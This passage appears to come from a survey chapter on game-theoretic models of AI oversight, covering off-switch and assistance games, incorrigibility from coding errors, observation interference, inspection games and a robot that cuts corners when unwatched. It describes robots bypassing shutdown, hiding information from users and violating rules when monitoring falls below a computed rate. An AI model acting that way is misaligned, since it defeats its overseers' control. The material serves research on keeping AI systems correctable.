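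The case of several supervisors is less clear-cut. Suppose the robot maximises the sum of two supervisors' payoffs, and only the first can switch the robot off. The action is worth +10 or −10 to the first, with the same probabilities as before, and always 12 to the second. The expected total is 2 + 12 = 14 if the robot acts at once and 6 + 7.2 = 13.2 if it defers. The robot will therefore bypass the first supervisor, which serves the two of them better on average. Whether this counts as misbehaviour depends on whether the first supervisor was supposed to have a veto or just a vote, which the shared reward doesn't specify.

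### Errors in the robot's model

A programming error can remove a robot's incentive to defer even if the robot has one principal and no private gain. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) describes a robot choosing between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability. (CIRL stands for cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, another name for assistance games.) The risky action is worth either 2 or −50, but one robot in ten has a sign error in its code and computes the value as 2 + 52θ.

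The faulty robot rates the risky action above the safe one whatever θ is, so nothing the human does to reveal θ will change its choice. In 5% of all cases the robot is faulty and θ is 1, and the human loses 50, which lowers the game's expected value by 2.5. No outcome is worth more than 2, so the expected value is negative whatever the human does. Adding a shutdown order doesn't help, because the faulty robot expects to lose by obeying it.

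The off-switch theorem requires the robot's beliefs about θ to be correct given the evidence. Here they aren't, and further evidence won't correct them. Carey then tries several repairs:

- If the robot's builders hard-code obedience to the shutdown order, the human can recommend the safe action and shut down any robot that ignores the advice. This gives an expected value of 0.9. But it fails if the robot can take a route on which the human never gets the chance to give the order.
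- If the builders reward the robot heavily for shutting down, a working robot shuts itself down too, and the human gets nothing.
- If they pay the robot exactly what it would have earned by continuing, it accepts shutdown when avoiding the switch costs it slightly, but not when avoiding the switch brings a slight gain.

Carey concludes that shutdown should depend on a small module that engineers can verify separately, and thinks it feasible to describe such a system as an assistance game. One reply in the discussion of *CIRL corrigibility is fragile* is that any method can fail if somebody implements it wrongly, though some are more fragile than others. This is true, but an off switch is meant for when something else has gone wrong, so one that works only if the rest of the program is correct is a poor safeguard.

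Another approach is to rank the robot's objectives instead of adding them up. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) gives the robot separate rewards for safety and for its task, and uses the task reward only to choose among options that the safety rewards leave open. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, likewise give a shutdown instruction absolute priority over the task. With such a ranking, no private gain b is large enough to make the robot disobey, but the ranking doesn't protect against a sign error in the highest-ranked reward.

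### Mistaken humans

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. It would be irresponsible for the car to offer the toddler an off switch. To model less extreme cases, they assume that the human allows the action with probability 1/(1 + e^(−U/β)). The human makes more mistakes when β is higher and when less is at stake.

In the example with U = ±10, a β of 10 means the human makes the wrong decision 27% of the time. Deferring is then worth 3.3 instead of 6, which is still better than acting at once. If the human errs with probability e, deferring is worth 6 − 10e, so the robot defers as long as e is below 40%, the robot's own probability of being wrong if it acts. If the robot becomes 95% sure the action is good, it defers only to a human who errs less than 5% of the time.

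According to the *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018), Milli and colleagues consider it a feature that the robot may ignore a mistaken human's shutdown command, while Carey considers it a bug. If the robot's probabilities are accurate, ignoring the command raises the human's expected payoff. But a robot with a sign error will conclude just as confidently that the human is mistaken, so the human can't tell the two robots apart by their confidence.

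Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find that a robot with exaggerated uncertainty defers more but produces less value, and that value falls more steeply when the robot has more actions to choose from. Benavoli and colleagues prove that when the human is only boundedly rational, the robot must represent its uncertainty about the human's utility to stay under supervision. A learning system that outputs a single best estimate of that utility doesn't meet this condition.

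They also point out that a careful person can look careless to a robot. If the robot makes someone choose between two options that the person can't compare, the person may pick one today and the other tomorrow. The robot will treat the reversal as an error and trust the person less. Their proposed remedy is to let people answer that neither option is better.

*The Specification Trap* (Spizzirri, 2026) goes further and argues that human values don't form a utility function, because liberty, mercy and honesty share no common measure. On this view θ doesn't exist, and a robot that searches for it has already made a moral assumption. Allowing for incomplete preferences answers part of this objection. But Spizzirri points out that a system still has to pick one action, which means weighting the values, choosing arbitrarily or asking a human each time. Asking is feasible for an errand with a parcel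 but much harder for a system that makes thousands of decisions an hour.

Asking also has a cost. Freedman and Gleave (2022), in *CIRL corrigibility is fragile*, show that small changes to three assumptions can produce a robot that resists correction: that the game has a single round, that the human is rational and that feedback is free. In the worked example, the robot stops asking if a question costs more than 4, the difference between deferring and acting. (The Oversight Game, a later generalisation, extends the off-switch game to a sequence of decisions.)

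### When the human and the robot see different things

The off-switch game also assumes that the human knows everything the robot knows. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, drop this assumption. In their main example, a human wants an AI assistant to delete some files. Only the human knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the assistant knows whether the code for deleting the files is of the legacy or the modern type. The four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these shared payoffs:

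| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the assistant always asks first, the human learns nothing about the code. The human's best policy is then to refuse on version 1.0, where the average payoff is −1, and agree on version 2.0, where it is 2, which gives an expected payoff of 1. The pair do better if the assistant runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code. The human can then infer from being asked that the code is modern, and can refuse on version 1.0 and agree on version 2.0. The expected payoff rises to (3 − 1 + 0 + 5)/4 = 1.75. So a perfectly helpful assistant should sometimes act without asking, even when the human is perfectly rational.

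An assistant can always defer without loss if the human knows everything it knows, and it never needs to defer if it knows everything the human knows. Garber and colleagues show that between these extremes, giving the human more information can make the assistant defer less. In a variant with versions 1.0, 1.1 and 2.0, the assistant should always ask if the user sees only the first digit. If the user can see the full version number, the assistant should run one of the two types of code without asking. The extra information raises the expected payoff from 1 to 4/3 but reduces the human's control.

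The assistant could instead tell the human what type of code it has. The human could then approve exactly the two good combinations, which would raise the payoff to 2. Garber and colleagues prove that an assistant able to communicate everything it has observed can always defer. But if it can send only a limited number of different messages, adding one more can make it defer less.

They also consider why anyone should object to a robot that bypasses the human only when this maximises the human's payoff. They answer that a payoff function may leave out some of what the human cares about, presumably including being asked. They leave open how often cases like their examples arise in practice.

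A helpful assistant may also have reason to limit what the human sees. Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2024), in *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, identify three such reasons:

- The assistant may want to pass on something it knows. If it can't send messages, it can hide incompatible software versions from a list so that the user picks one that works.
- It may want to learn the user's preferences. By making two similar computers look different, it can find out which kind the user would choose.
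- It may want to prevent mistakes. In one example, the better of two commands is worth either 1 or 7 and the worse is worth 0. A full manual gives the exact values, while a summary says only which command is better. A user who is prone to error, in the sense of the formula above with β = 1, earns 3.93 on average with the summary and 3.86 with the manual.

Hiding the incompatible versions doesn't mislead a user who knows that the assistant does this, because the user can infer from the shortened list which versions are compatible. Emmons and colleagues also prove that a rational human and the assistant can do as well as possible without any hiding if they can communicate freely in both directions. They add that real communication takes time and that people and assistants sometimes misunderstand each other. The third reason remains even if neither side has private information, because it comes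 from the user's errors.

Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, list conditions that together guarantee that an assistance-game robot shuts down when it should. Two of the conditions are that the human never requests an unnecessary shutdown and that the robot knows what the human has observed. The second is unlikely to hold when the human is supervising from another room.

### Assistance games in practice

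Until recently, researchers had solved assistance games only in small settings, with fewer than 20 possible goals. Laidlaw and colleagues built one with more than 10^400 possible goals. In a version of the video game Minecraft, a person and an AI assistant build a house on a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 blocks. Only the person can see the blueprint. Both gain a point whenever either of them correctly places or removes a block, and both lose a point whenever either does so incorrectly.

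The researchers first trained assistants with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common method of learning by trial and error. These assistants learned to do almost nothing, because an assistant that hasn't yet worked out the goal mostly places blocks wrongly. AssistanceZero separates working out the goal from choosing actions. One part of its neural network predicts the blueprint and another predicts what the person will do next. It uses these predictions to simulate sequences of moves and choose among them, as the program AlphaZero does in chess and Go.

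With a simulated partner, AssistanceZero built 27% of the house, compared with 7% for the best PPO version, and cut the partner's building actions from 200 to 158. The researchers had also tried rewarding the assistant only for blocks it placed itself. They did this only to encourage PPO to act, but the reward is a private gain of the kind represented by b. They warn that it could be dangerous, because the assistant might stop the person from building in order to place the blocks itself.

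They also compared AssistanceZero with two assistants trained by imitation. One learned to predict what a person building alone would do. The other received further training on recordings of an expert helper, much as developers fine-tune language models on example answers. For this comparison, they used a more realistic simulated partner that combined imitation of real players with planning.

| Assistant | Partner's building actions | Share built by assistant |
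|---|---|---|
| None | 245 | – |
| Predicts a lone builder | 240 | 2.3% |
| Also imitates an expert helper | 241 | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 179 | 26.0% |

Laidlaw and colleagues then tested the assistants with real people. Each participant built the same house once for practice and then four more times in random order: alone, with the imitation-trained helper, with AssistanceZero and with a human expert. They rated the imitation-trained helper 1.7 for helpfulness on a five-point scale, AssistanceZero 3.1 and the expert 4.0. They also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. Several were impressed by how it learned from corrections. When it built a wall too high and the person broke one block, it inferred the right height and removed the other extra blocks.

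Responding to a broken block is a mild form of deference, but the experiment had no off switch and the assistant had no reason to resist one. The experiment is good evidence that uncertainty about the goal can make an assistant more useful, but it doesn't test whether that uncertainty keeps an assistant under control.

AssistanceZero has no guarantee of how close it comes to the best possible play. Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, provide the first efficient learning methods with such a guarantee. The human and the assistant play T rounds, and the human's preference can change from round to round, but not in response to what the players do. The researchers compare the pair's total reward with 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of what the best fixed pair of strategies would have earned. The total shortfall grows no faster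 than about T^(3/4), so the average shortfall per round approaches zero, and the bound on it halves with every sixteenfold increase in the number of rounds. If the players agree on a code in advance, the total shortfall grows no faster than about T^(1/2), and a fourfold increase is enough to halve the bound on the average. No efficient method can guarantee more than 63% unless RP = NP, a widely doubted equality in complexity theory.

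The guarantee holds only if the human also follows a prescribed learning algorithm. The human's part is harder than the robot's because it requires working out a good joint strategy for both players in each round. People don't choose their actions that way, so the result is better understood as a limit on what a team could learn than as a prediction of how a person and a robot would perform.

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, study games that require less of the human, because a single well-chosen action can reveal the goal. In their example, a person and a robot have stacked two blocks, and the person wants one of two shapes. Shape A needs the next block at the side, while shape B needs one block at the side and one on top, in either order.

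An ordinary robot assumes that the person acts as if working alone, so it expects that the person will always put a block at the side if the goal is A, and will do so half the time if it is B. If the robot initially gives A a probability of 20%, seeing a block at the side raises this only to 0.2/(0.2 + 0.4), or 33%. The robot therefore puts the last block on top and completes B. If the person puts a block on top instead, the robot adds one at the side and again completes B. A person who wants A cannot get it whenever the robot's initial probability of A is below one third.

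Lazarski and Fernández Fisac's robot assumes that the person chooses actions to inform it. Someone who wanted B would put the block on top, since that rules out A, so the robot interprets a block at the side as a request for A. The person can now get either shape. The robot could misread someone who wants B but happens to start at the side without trying to signal anything. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply that even if its model of the person is inaccurate, such a robot responds more to what the person does, which gives the person more control over the result.

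## What changes when the human and the robot are treated as opponents?

A robot in an assistance game assumes that the person's actions serve a goal they share. For safety, engineers sometimes design a robot to assume instead that the person will do whatever is worst for the robot. Few pedestrians want to collide with a delivery robot, but a path that avoids a pedestrian who is trying to hit the robot will also avoid one who is looking at a phone.

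### Minimax and the value of moving second

A minimax player finds the worst result each option could lead to, then picks the option whose worst result is least bad. Suppose a drone has to get past a worker. The numbers below are illustrative penalties for the drone, so lower is better.

| | Worker steps left | Worker steps right |
|---|---|---|
| Drone passes on the left | 10 | 1 |
| Drone passes on the right | 1 | 10 |
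| Drone waits | 4 | 4 |

The drone's minimax choice is to wait, because waiting always carries a penalty of 4, while passing on either side could carry a penalty of 10. That 4 is the game's upper value, the lowest penalty the drone can guarantee if it commits first and the worker can respond. If the worker commits first, the drone can pass on the other side with a penalty of 1, which is the lower value. The upper value is never below the lower one, because a player who moves second can always ignore the other's move.

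Randomising can close the gap between the upper and lower values. In the theft game, the robot never escapes if it has to reveal its exit, and always escapes if it knows which door the supervisor is guarding. If it picks its exit by tossing a coin, it escapes half the time, even if the supervisor knows it is doing this. John von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 shows that the two values are equal in every zero-sum game with a finite number of options if both players may randomise.

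### A drone that plans for the worst

*Safe Interactions via Monte Carlo Linear-Quadratic Games* (Christie and Losey, 2025) applies minimax planning to robots that move near people. The robot commits to a sequence of movements and calculates which human movements would then raise its cost the most. Because the robot doesn't randomise, and the costs and motions are usually too irregular, there is no guarantee that the upper and lower values are equal. Christie and Losey therefore aim for the upper value, since relying on the lower one would mean assuming that the robot could see the person's moves in advance.

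Exact methods of finding such a plan need time and memory that grow exponentially with the size of the problem. Christie and Losey's method, MCLQ, approximates the plan in three steps:

1. It simplifies the problem so that the motions are linear and the costs are quadratic. In this simplified game the upper and lower values coincide, and standard equations give the best movements for both players. These serve as a first guess.
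2. It returns to the original problem, holds the robot's plan fixed and makes random changes to the human's movements, keeping those that raise the robot's cost.
3. It holds the human's movements fixed and makes random changes to the robot's plan, keeping those that lower the cost. Then it goes back to step 2, because the new plan may have a different worst case.

The search occasionally keeps a change that makes the plan worse, so that it doesn't get stuck on a plan that is only better than very similar ones. The longer it runs, the more likely it is to come close to the best plan. But a drone in flight can't search for long, so there is no strict guarantee that its plan will be close to the best.

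Christie and Losey first tested MCLQ in simulations. With two moving points, for which the simplification in step 1 is exact, it did about as well as the other methods. With two cars, it came closer to the exact solution than methods that rely on the simplification alone, and it was the fastest. Computing the exact solution took more than an hour. The simulated humans had their own destinations and weren't trying to obstruct the robot.

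In a study with 24 people, each participant built a Lego tower from blocks scattered around a room while a small drone circled to monitor the work. The drone used MCLQ for five minutes and one of the simplified methods for another five. Christie and Losey counted a collision whenever the drone came within half a metre of the person. The drone had significantly fewer collisions with MCLQ, and the number of laps it completed didn't differ significantly between methods. Participants also rated the drone as safer and more attentive when it used MCLQ. Both methods plan by solving a game, so the study doesn't show how either compares with a method that assumes its predictions are correct.

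Trusting predictions can be better, because a robot that allows for every possible human movement may keep backing away and never finish its job. MCLQ therefore has a safety margin, λ, which limits how far the worst case it considers can depart from the robot's prediction. Suppose the drone in the table predicts that the worker will step left. It passes on the right if the margin is zero and waits if the margin is wide. If the prediction is right 90% of the time, passing on the right has an average cost of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 10 = 1.9. Waiting has more than twice that cost, but is the only option that never risks a cost of 10.

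In a simulation with up to ten people, a higher λ led to fewer collisions and longer routes. A robot that expected people to follow it kept further away from them and made less progress towards its goal.

### An opponent's mistake and a partner's mistake

In a zero-sum game, a minimax strategy guarantees at least the value of the game against any opponent, and the opponent's mistakes can only improve the result. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) gives an example in which a program makes a move that should earn it 3 points if the human replies well, but the human replies badly and the program gets 7.

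In a common-payoff game, the same kind of mistake hurts both players. In the paper's second example, the program makes a move that is best only if the human gives the right reply, which would earn both players 8 points. The human gives the wrong one, and both get 1, the worst result in the game.

A robot can also use minimax reasoning with a partner, but it gives up much of what they could achieve together. In the errand where the robot and the supervisor each fetch one item, both get 3 if the robot fetches the parcel and the supervisor fetches the coffee. A robot that plans for the worst case should go for the coffee 60% of the time and the parcel 40% of the time, which gives 1.2 on average whatever the supervisor does. If the supervisor always goes for the coffee, the robot would get 3 every time by always going for the parcel.

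### Cooking with people

Programs have beaten human experts at games such as Go and StarCraft after training with other programs, often earlier versions of themselves. Carroll and colleagues suspected that this works because the games are competitive, and that the same training would produce poor partners. They tested the idea in a simplified version of the video game *Overcooked* with five kitchen layouts. Two cooks put onions in a pot, wait for the soup, and serve it on a dish, earning 20 points as a team for each soup.

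The researchers recorded about 16 games between pairs of people in each layout and split the recordings in half. They trained a program on each half to imitate human play. One program served as a training partner for a new agent, and the other stood in for an unfamiliar human in the simulations.

Agents that had trained only with themselves or with each other did very well when paired the same way. When paired with the stand-in for a human, they struggled to do as well as a program that only imitated people. The agent that had trained with a human imitator did much better. A planning program did badly even with a model of its human partner, because the model was slightly wrong and the program got stuck in loops. It improved only when the researchers gave it the exact model of the stand-in.

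Carroll and colleagues then had 60 people each play all five layouts with one of three agents. The agent trained with an imitator scored higher than either of the others in three layouts and about as well as the better of them in the remaining two. Its overall advantage over each was statistically significant, but smaller than in the simulations. The researchers suggest that people learned to work around the other agents' habits, which the stand-in used in the simulations couldn't do.

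Some of those habits were easy to see, and they did no harm when both cooks had them. In a ring-shaped kitchen, self-trained agents expected everyone to go round in one direction and kept bumping into people until the people gave way. In a kitchen with two pots, they used only the top one, and waited there even when the human had decided to fill the bottom one.

Later work trains agents with a wider range of partners. Fictitious co-play (FCP) trains an agent with a pool of varied artificial partners, but *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) shows that this isn't enough if the partners all pursue the highest score. When a person who dislikes onions tried to make tomato soup, the FCP agent added onions and made a worthless mixture. The paper instead includes partners with their own preferences, even when those preferences lower the score.

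*Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) trains an agent, CoMeDi, to cope with many different conventions for dividing the work. In a study with 25 people, it was the only one of four agents to beat the average score of people paired with an expert human in the ring-shaped kitchen, though the difference was barely statistically significant (p = 0.045). *CooT* (2025) presents an agent that adapts to an unfamiliar partner during play, without further training. The 2019 experiments therefore show a weakness of agents trained only with others like themselves, not a limit on how well machines can cooperate with people.

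### The inspection game

*Overcooked* rewards both cooks equally, so neither has a reason to shirk. In an inspection game, the inspectee has some incentive to break a rule, and an inspector with limited resources checks whether the inspectee is following it. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) lists arms control, tax audits, fare evasion and pollution among the applications. In the general version below, each cell gives the inspectee's payoff first and the inspector's second.

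| | Inspect | Don't inspect |
|---|---|---|
| Comply | a, A | c, C |
| Violate | b, B | d, D |

Four inequalities make this an inspection game:

- a > b: an inspectee who expects an inspection does better to comply.
- d > c: an inspectee who expects no inspection does better to violate.
- C > A: inspecting a compliant inspectee wastes effort.
- B > D: catching a violation is better for the inspector than missing it.

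As in the supervised delivery, none of the four cells is a pure equilibrium, because each inequality gives one player a reason to leave one of them. Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, reach the same result for a language model whose answers a second model can audit.

To find the mixed equilibrium, let q be the probability of an inspection and p the probability of a violation. Complying is worth qa + (1 − q)c to the inspectee, and violating is worth qb + (1 − q)d. Setting these equal gives

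q = (d − c) / [(a − b) + (d − c)]

Here d − c is what the inspectee gains from an undetected violation, and a − b is what it loses if the inspector catches one. Making the inspector indifferent in the same way gives

p = (C − A) / [(C − A) + (B − D)]

where C − A is the cost of a needless inspection and B − D is the benefit of catching a violation. In the supervised delivery, q = 1/(2 + 1), or one third, and p = 1/(1 + 3), or one quarter, as before. A heavier penalty for the inspectee increases a − b, so it lowers the equilibrium rate of inspection but not the rate of violation.

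In this equilibrium, the players choose at random with fixed probabilities, so there is no pattern for either to learn. Real players, however, look for patterns. Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, had 67 people play 150 rounds as an employee who can work or shirk. The participants believed that the employer was another person, but it was an algorithm that anticipated their reactions. The equilibrium's fixed probabilities fitted the participants' choices less well than a model in which the employee tracks the employer's past choices and considers how the employer will react.

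Sohail and colleagues gave several language models the same job. GPT-5 earned about as much as the people did, and so did GPT-4.1 when the researchers first asked it to predict the employer's choice. Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek earned less even with that prompt. Because the employer was an algorithm, the experiment can't show how two people would end up playing against each other. But it suggests that people and AI systems may both learn to exploit a predictable inspector.

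### The inspector's gain from commitment

Maschler (1966), in *A price leadership method for solving the inspector's non‐constant‐sum game*, considered an inspector who can announce a mixed strategy in advance. The inspectee can't make a matching announcement, because someone who has promised to follow a rule can't openly threaten to break it.

In the delivery game, the robot gets a payoff of 2 for making two trips. If it uses one tray instead, it gets 3 when unwatched and 0 if the supervisor stops it. If the supervisor announces how often they will watch and keeps to it, the robot chooses whichever plan is better for it at that rate.

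| Supervisor's commitment | Robot's reply | Supervisor's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Never watch | One tray | −2 |
| Watch 30% of deliveries | One tray | −1.1 |
| Watch 34% of deliveries | Two trips | 3.66 |
| Always watch | Two trips | 3 |
| None (mixed equilibrium) | One tray, one time in four | 2.5 |

At a rate of 30%, the tray is worth 0.7 × 3 = 2.1 to the robot, slightly more than two trips. At 34%, it is worth 1.98, slightly less. The threshold of one third is a simple example of a trust boundary. At exactly one third, the robot is indifferent, and game theorists usually assume that it then complies, because the supervisor could make it prefer compliance by watching very slightly more.

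The supervisor watches about as often as in the mixed equilibrium but gains more than a point, because the robot now always makes two trips. Without a commitment, a supervisor who was confident of this would stop watching, and the robot would then switch to the tray. Commitment removes the supervisor's option to stop, so the supervisor must keep watching a robot that has never broken the rule, and the robot must have reason to believe this will continue. Von Stengel suggests that the inspector use a roulette wheel or another random device whose probabilities the inspectee can verify.

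*Inspection games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) describes leadership of this kind as a natural fit for inspections. *Leadership with commitment to mixed strategies* (von Stengel and Zamir, 2004) proves more generally that a player who can commit to a mixed strategy does at least as well as in any Nash equilibrium of the game without commitment.

In a zero-sum game, though, the leader does no better, as the coin toss in the theft game shows. The supervisor gains in the delivery game because the robot can switch from mixing to always making two trips without doing worse itself, and the switch greatly benefits the supervisor.

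Commitment is less effective if the inspector has only a fixed number of inspections and the inspectee can count them. Von Stengel analyses a game that lasts several periods and ends if the inspector catches a violation. Suppose there are ten periods and one inspection, and the inspectee, if caught, loses only the chance to continue. The inspector should commit to inspecting one period chosen at random, with each period equally likely. The inspectee then complies until the inspection has taken place and violates in every remaining period, an average of 4.5 violations.

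In von Stengel's model, the best probability of inspecting in each period depends on how many periods and inspections are left, but not on how many violations the inspectee has planned or committed. The inspector can therefore follow the best schedule without knowing what happened in uninspected periods.

### Security games and airport checkpoints

A security game has a defender with too few guards to cover every target and an attacker who chooses where to strike. Ordóñez, Tambe and colleagues, in *Deployed Security Games for Patrol Planning*, treat the police as the leader because criminals can observe patrols over time and estimate how likely they are to meet one. Jain, Tsai and colleagues (2010), in *Software Assistants for Randomized Patrol Planning for the LAX Airport Police*, give these example payoffs for an attack on a single target:

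| | Target guarded | Target unguarded |
|---|---|---|
| Defender | 5 | −20 |
| Attacker | −10 | 30 |

If the defender guards the target with probability x, an attack is worth −10x + 30(1 − x) = 30 − 40x to the attacker. An attacker who gets 0 by staying away is therefore deterred once x exceeds 75%.

With several targets, the defender has to allow for the attacker moving from one to another. Suppose there is one guard and a second, less valuable target, where an attack is worth −10 to the attacker if the target is guarded and 10 if it isn't. If the guard spends half the time at each target, the attacker strikes the first and expects to gain 10. If the guard spends two thirds of the time at the first target and one third at the second, the attacker expects to gain only 3.3 from attacking either. Neither target is then a better choice for the attacker, though one guard isn't enough to deter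 the attack altogether.

The defender may also not know which kind of attacker it will face. Jain and colleagues assign each kind a payoff table and a probability, then look for the single patrol strategy that gives the defender the highest average payoff when each kind responds in its own way.

Police at Los Angeles International Airport have used ARMOR, a program based on this model, since August 2007 to randomise where they set up checkpoints on the roads into the airport and the routes of dog patrols in the terminals. People who make schedules by hand easily fall into patterns. The police can adjust the program's settings when circumstances change.

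By January 2009, police had inspected 285,589 vehicles at checkpoints scheduled by ARMOR. This shows that they could use the system on a large scale, but it doesn't measure how many attacks the system deterred, because they would have inspected about as many vehicles if nobody had planned an attack. Similar programs later scheduled air marshals on international flights and Coast Guard patrols in the port of Boston.

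### A goal that both sides can miss

Unlike the two sides in a security game, the delivery robot and its supervisor both lose when the supervisor has to stop a delivery. The general inspection game can represent this by lowering both the robot's payoff b and the supervisor's payoff B. In inspection models since Maschler's, even catching a violation is often bad for the inspector, because the system has failed to prevent it. But the payoffs don't show whether the inspectee loses because it pays a fine or because it fails to achieve its goal.

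A shared goal can greatly reduce how often a supervisor needs to watch the robot. Suppose the robot's designers make a completed delivery worth 5 points instead of 2, and the unwatched tray worth 6, so that the tray is still worth one point more than a delivery. The rate of watching needed to deter the robot falls from one third to 1/(5 + 1), or one sixth. A supervisor who saw the robot only as a potential rule-breaker would have no reason to look for this alternative to closer surveillance.

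The standard models also assume that the inspectee knows the rule. But the delivery robot doesn't know whether its supervisor is strict or lenient, so it may make two trips for someone who would have been happy with one. In the airport model, the defender is unsure about the other player instead. The models provide no way to ask the other player, and a thief would be unlikely to ask the police which door they are guarding. But a robot that wants the delivery to succeed could ask whether the tray is acceptable.

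If the supervisor and the robot both assume the worst of each other, both avoid their worst payoffs, but the supervisor wastes a lot of time. Watching guarantees the supervisor at least 1, while not watching risks −2, so a supervisor who reasons by minimax watches every delivery. The robot is sure of 2 if it makes two trips and could get 0 with the tray, so it always makes two trips. The supervisor gets 3 but would have gotten 4 without watching, because the robot would have made two trips anyway.

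## What will a robot do if it saves effort by cutting corners unwatched?

A supervisor who knows what a robot gains by cutting corners, and what it loses if somebody stops it, doesn't need to watch every delivery, only to look often enough that the robot can't expect to gain by cutting corners. Sengupta and colleagues work out how often that is for the coffee and the parcel, using a game that has more options and specifies losses in more detail than the 2×2 matrix of the supervised delivery. *Inference of Human's Observation Strategy for Monitoring Robot's Behavior* (Zahedi, Sengupta and Kambhampati, 2019) revised the argument and kept the numbers. The same three researchers published a journal version, *A Game-Theoretic Model of Trust in Human-Robot Teaming*, in 2025.

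### The rules of the game

The robot chooses between the safe plan, which is to make two trips, and the risky plan, which is to carry everything on one tray. The supervisor has three options: to check the plan before the robot starts, to watch the robot carry it out, or not to look at all. The game has these rules:

- The robot knows that its supervisor is either strict or lenient, but not which.
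- The safe plan costs the robot at least as much as the risky one, both to work out and to carry out.
- The robot doesn't lie about its plan, and it can't switch plans once it has started.
- The supervisor can stop the robot at any point, but does so only if the plan is unacceptable in the supervisor's own expected model.
- If the supervisor stops the robot, the robot pays a penalty for missing the goal and the supervisor suffers some inconvenience.
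- Checking and watching both cost the supervisor time and attention.

Sengupta and colleagues define trust by how much the supervisor risks. A supervisor who checks the plan can reject it before the robot acts. One who watches may have to step in after the robot has started, and one who doesn't look finds out only after the damage is done. Not looking therefore shows the most trust. The researchers study a supervisor who has no grounds for trust and assumes the robot will take the risky plan if it knows nobody is looking.

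The costs with a strict supervisor are as follows.

| Cost | Paid by | Risky plan | Safe plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working out the plan | Robot | 3.54 | 3.80 |
| Carrying it out in full | Robot | 10 | 14 |
| Carrying it out until stopped | Robot | 3 | – |
| Missing the goal | Robot | 20 | – |
| Checking the plan | Supervisor | 0.885 | 0.95 |
| Watching the execution | Supervisor | 1.5, until stopped | 8 |
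| Inconvenience of rejecting the plan | Supervisor | 0.95 | – |
| Inconvenience of stopping the robot midway | Supervisor | 8 | – |
| Blame for a violation nobody saw | Supervisor | 20 | – |

Adding up the costs in each case gives the payoff matrix, with the robot's payoff first. For example, if the supervisor checks a risky plan and rejects it, the robot loses 3.54 for working out the plan and 20 as a penalty, a total of 23.54. The supervisor loses 0.885 for checking and 0.95 for the inconvenience, a total of 1.835.

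| Strict supervisor | Check the plan | Watch the execution | Don't look |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risky plan | −23.54, −1.835 | −26.54, −9.5 | −13.54, −20 |
| Safe plan | −17.80, −0.95 | −17.80, −8 | −17.80, 0 |

A lenient supervisor never stops the robot, so the penalty, the inconvenience and the blame all disappear.

| Lenient supervisor | Check the plan | Watch the execution | Don't look |
|---|---|---|---|
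| Risky plan | −13.54, −0.885 | −13.54, −4 | −13.54, 0 |
| Safe plan | −17.80, −0.95 | −17.80, −8 | −17.80, 0 |

A lenient supervisor does best not to look, whatever the robot does. The robot then saves 4.26 by using one tray, and nobody minds.

### Why neither side can settle

With a strict supervisor, every combination gives somebody a reason to change:

1. If the supervisor doesn't look, the robot does better with the risky plan, at −13.54 instead of −17.80.
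2. If the robot takes the risky plan, the supervisor does best to check it, at −1.835 instead of −9.5 for watching or −20 for not looking.
3. If the supervisor checks the plan, the robot does better with the safe one, at −17.80 instead of −23.54.
4. If the robot takes the safe plan, the supervisor does best not to look, which leads back to the first step.

The game against a strict supervisor therefore has no pure equilibrium. *Inspection and crime prevention* (2013) attributes the same cycle to the conflict of interests in any inspection game.

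The supervisor never watches the execution in this cycle, because checking the plan is better for them whichever plan the robot has chosen. If the plan is risky, the supervisor's loss is 1.835 from checking and 9.5 from watching. If it is safe, the losses are 0.95 and 8. With these numbers, the supervisor would have reason to watch only if checks were unreliable.

The rule that the robot doesn't lie is therefore important. If the robot could show the supervisor a safe plan with no extra effort and then carry out the risky one, checking plans would not deter it, and the supervisor would have to watch it work.

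The strict supervisor's matrix can be split into a shared and an opposed part, as with the supervised delivery.

| Choices | Shared part, to each | Opposed part, to the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Risky plan, checked | −12.69 | −10.85 |
| Risky plan, watched | −18.02 | −8.52 |
| Risky plan, nobody looks | −16.77 | 3.23 |
| Safe plan, checked | −9.38 | −8.43 |
| Safe plan, watched | −12.90 | −4.90 |
| Safe plan, nobody looks | −8.90 | −8.90 |

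The shared part is highest when the robot makes two trips and nobody looks, so the pair would choose that as a team. The opposed part is highest when the robot uses one tray and nobody looks. Both sides want the supervisor free to do something else, but they disagree about what the robot should do in the meantime.

The split depends on how much weight the robot's effort gets relative to the supervisor's trouble. If they count equally, the shared part is highest for the safe plan, which takes the robot 4.26 more units of effort but saves the supervisor 20 units of trouble. If one unit of effort counted for more than 4.7 units of trouble, the shared part would be highest for the risky plan.

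### The trust boundary

Since no pair of fixed choices is stable, Sengupta and colleagues ask which mixtures of checking, watching and not looking would make the robot choose the safe plan. Let qN be the probability that the supervisor doesn't look and qE the probability that the supervisor watches the execution. The probability of checking the plan is then 1 − qE − qN. The safe plan is always worth −17.80 to the robot. The risky plan is worth

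−23.54(1 − qE − qN) − 26.54qE − 13.54qN = −23.54 − 3qE + 10qN

on average. The robot prefers the safe plan if this is less than −17.80, which means

10qN − 3qE < 5.74

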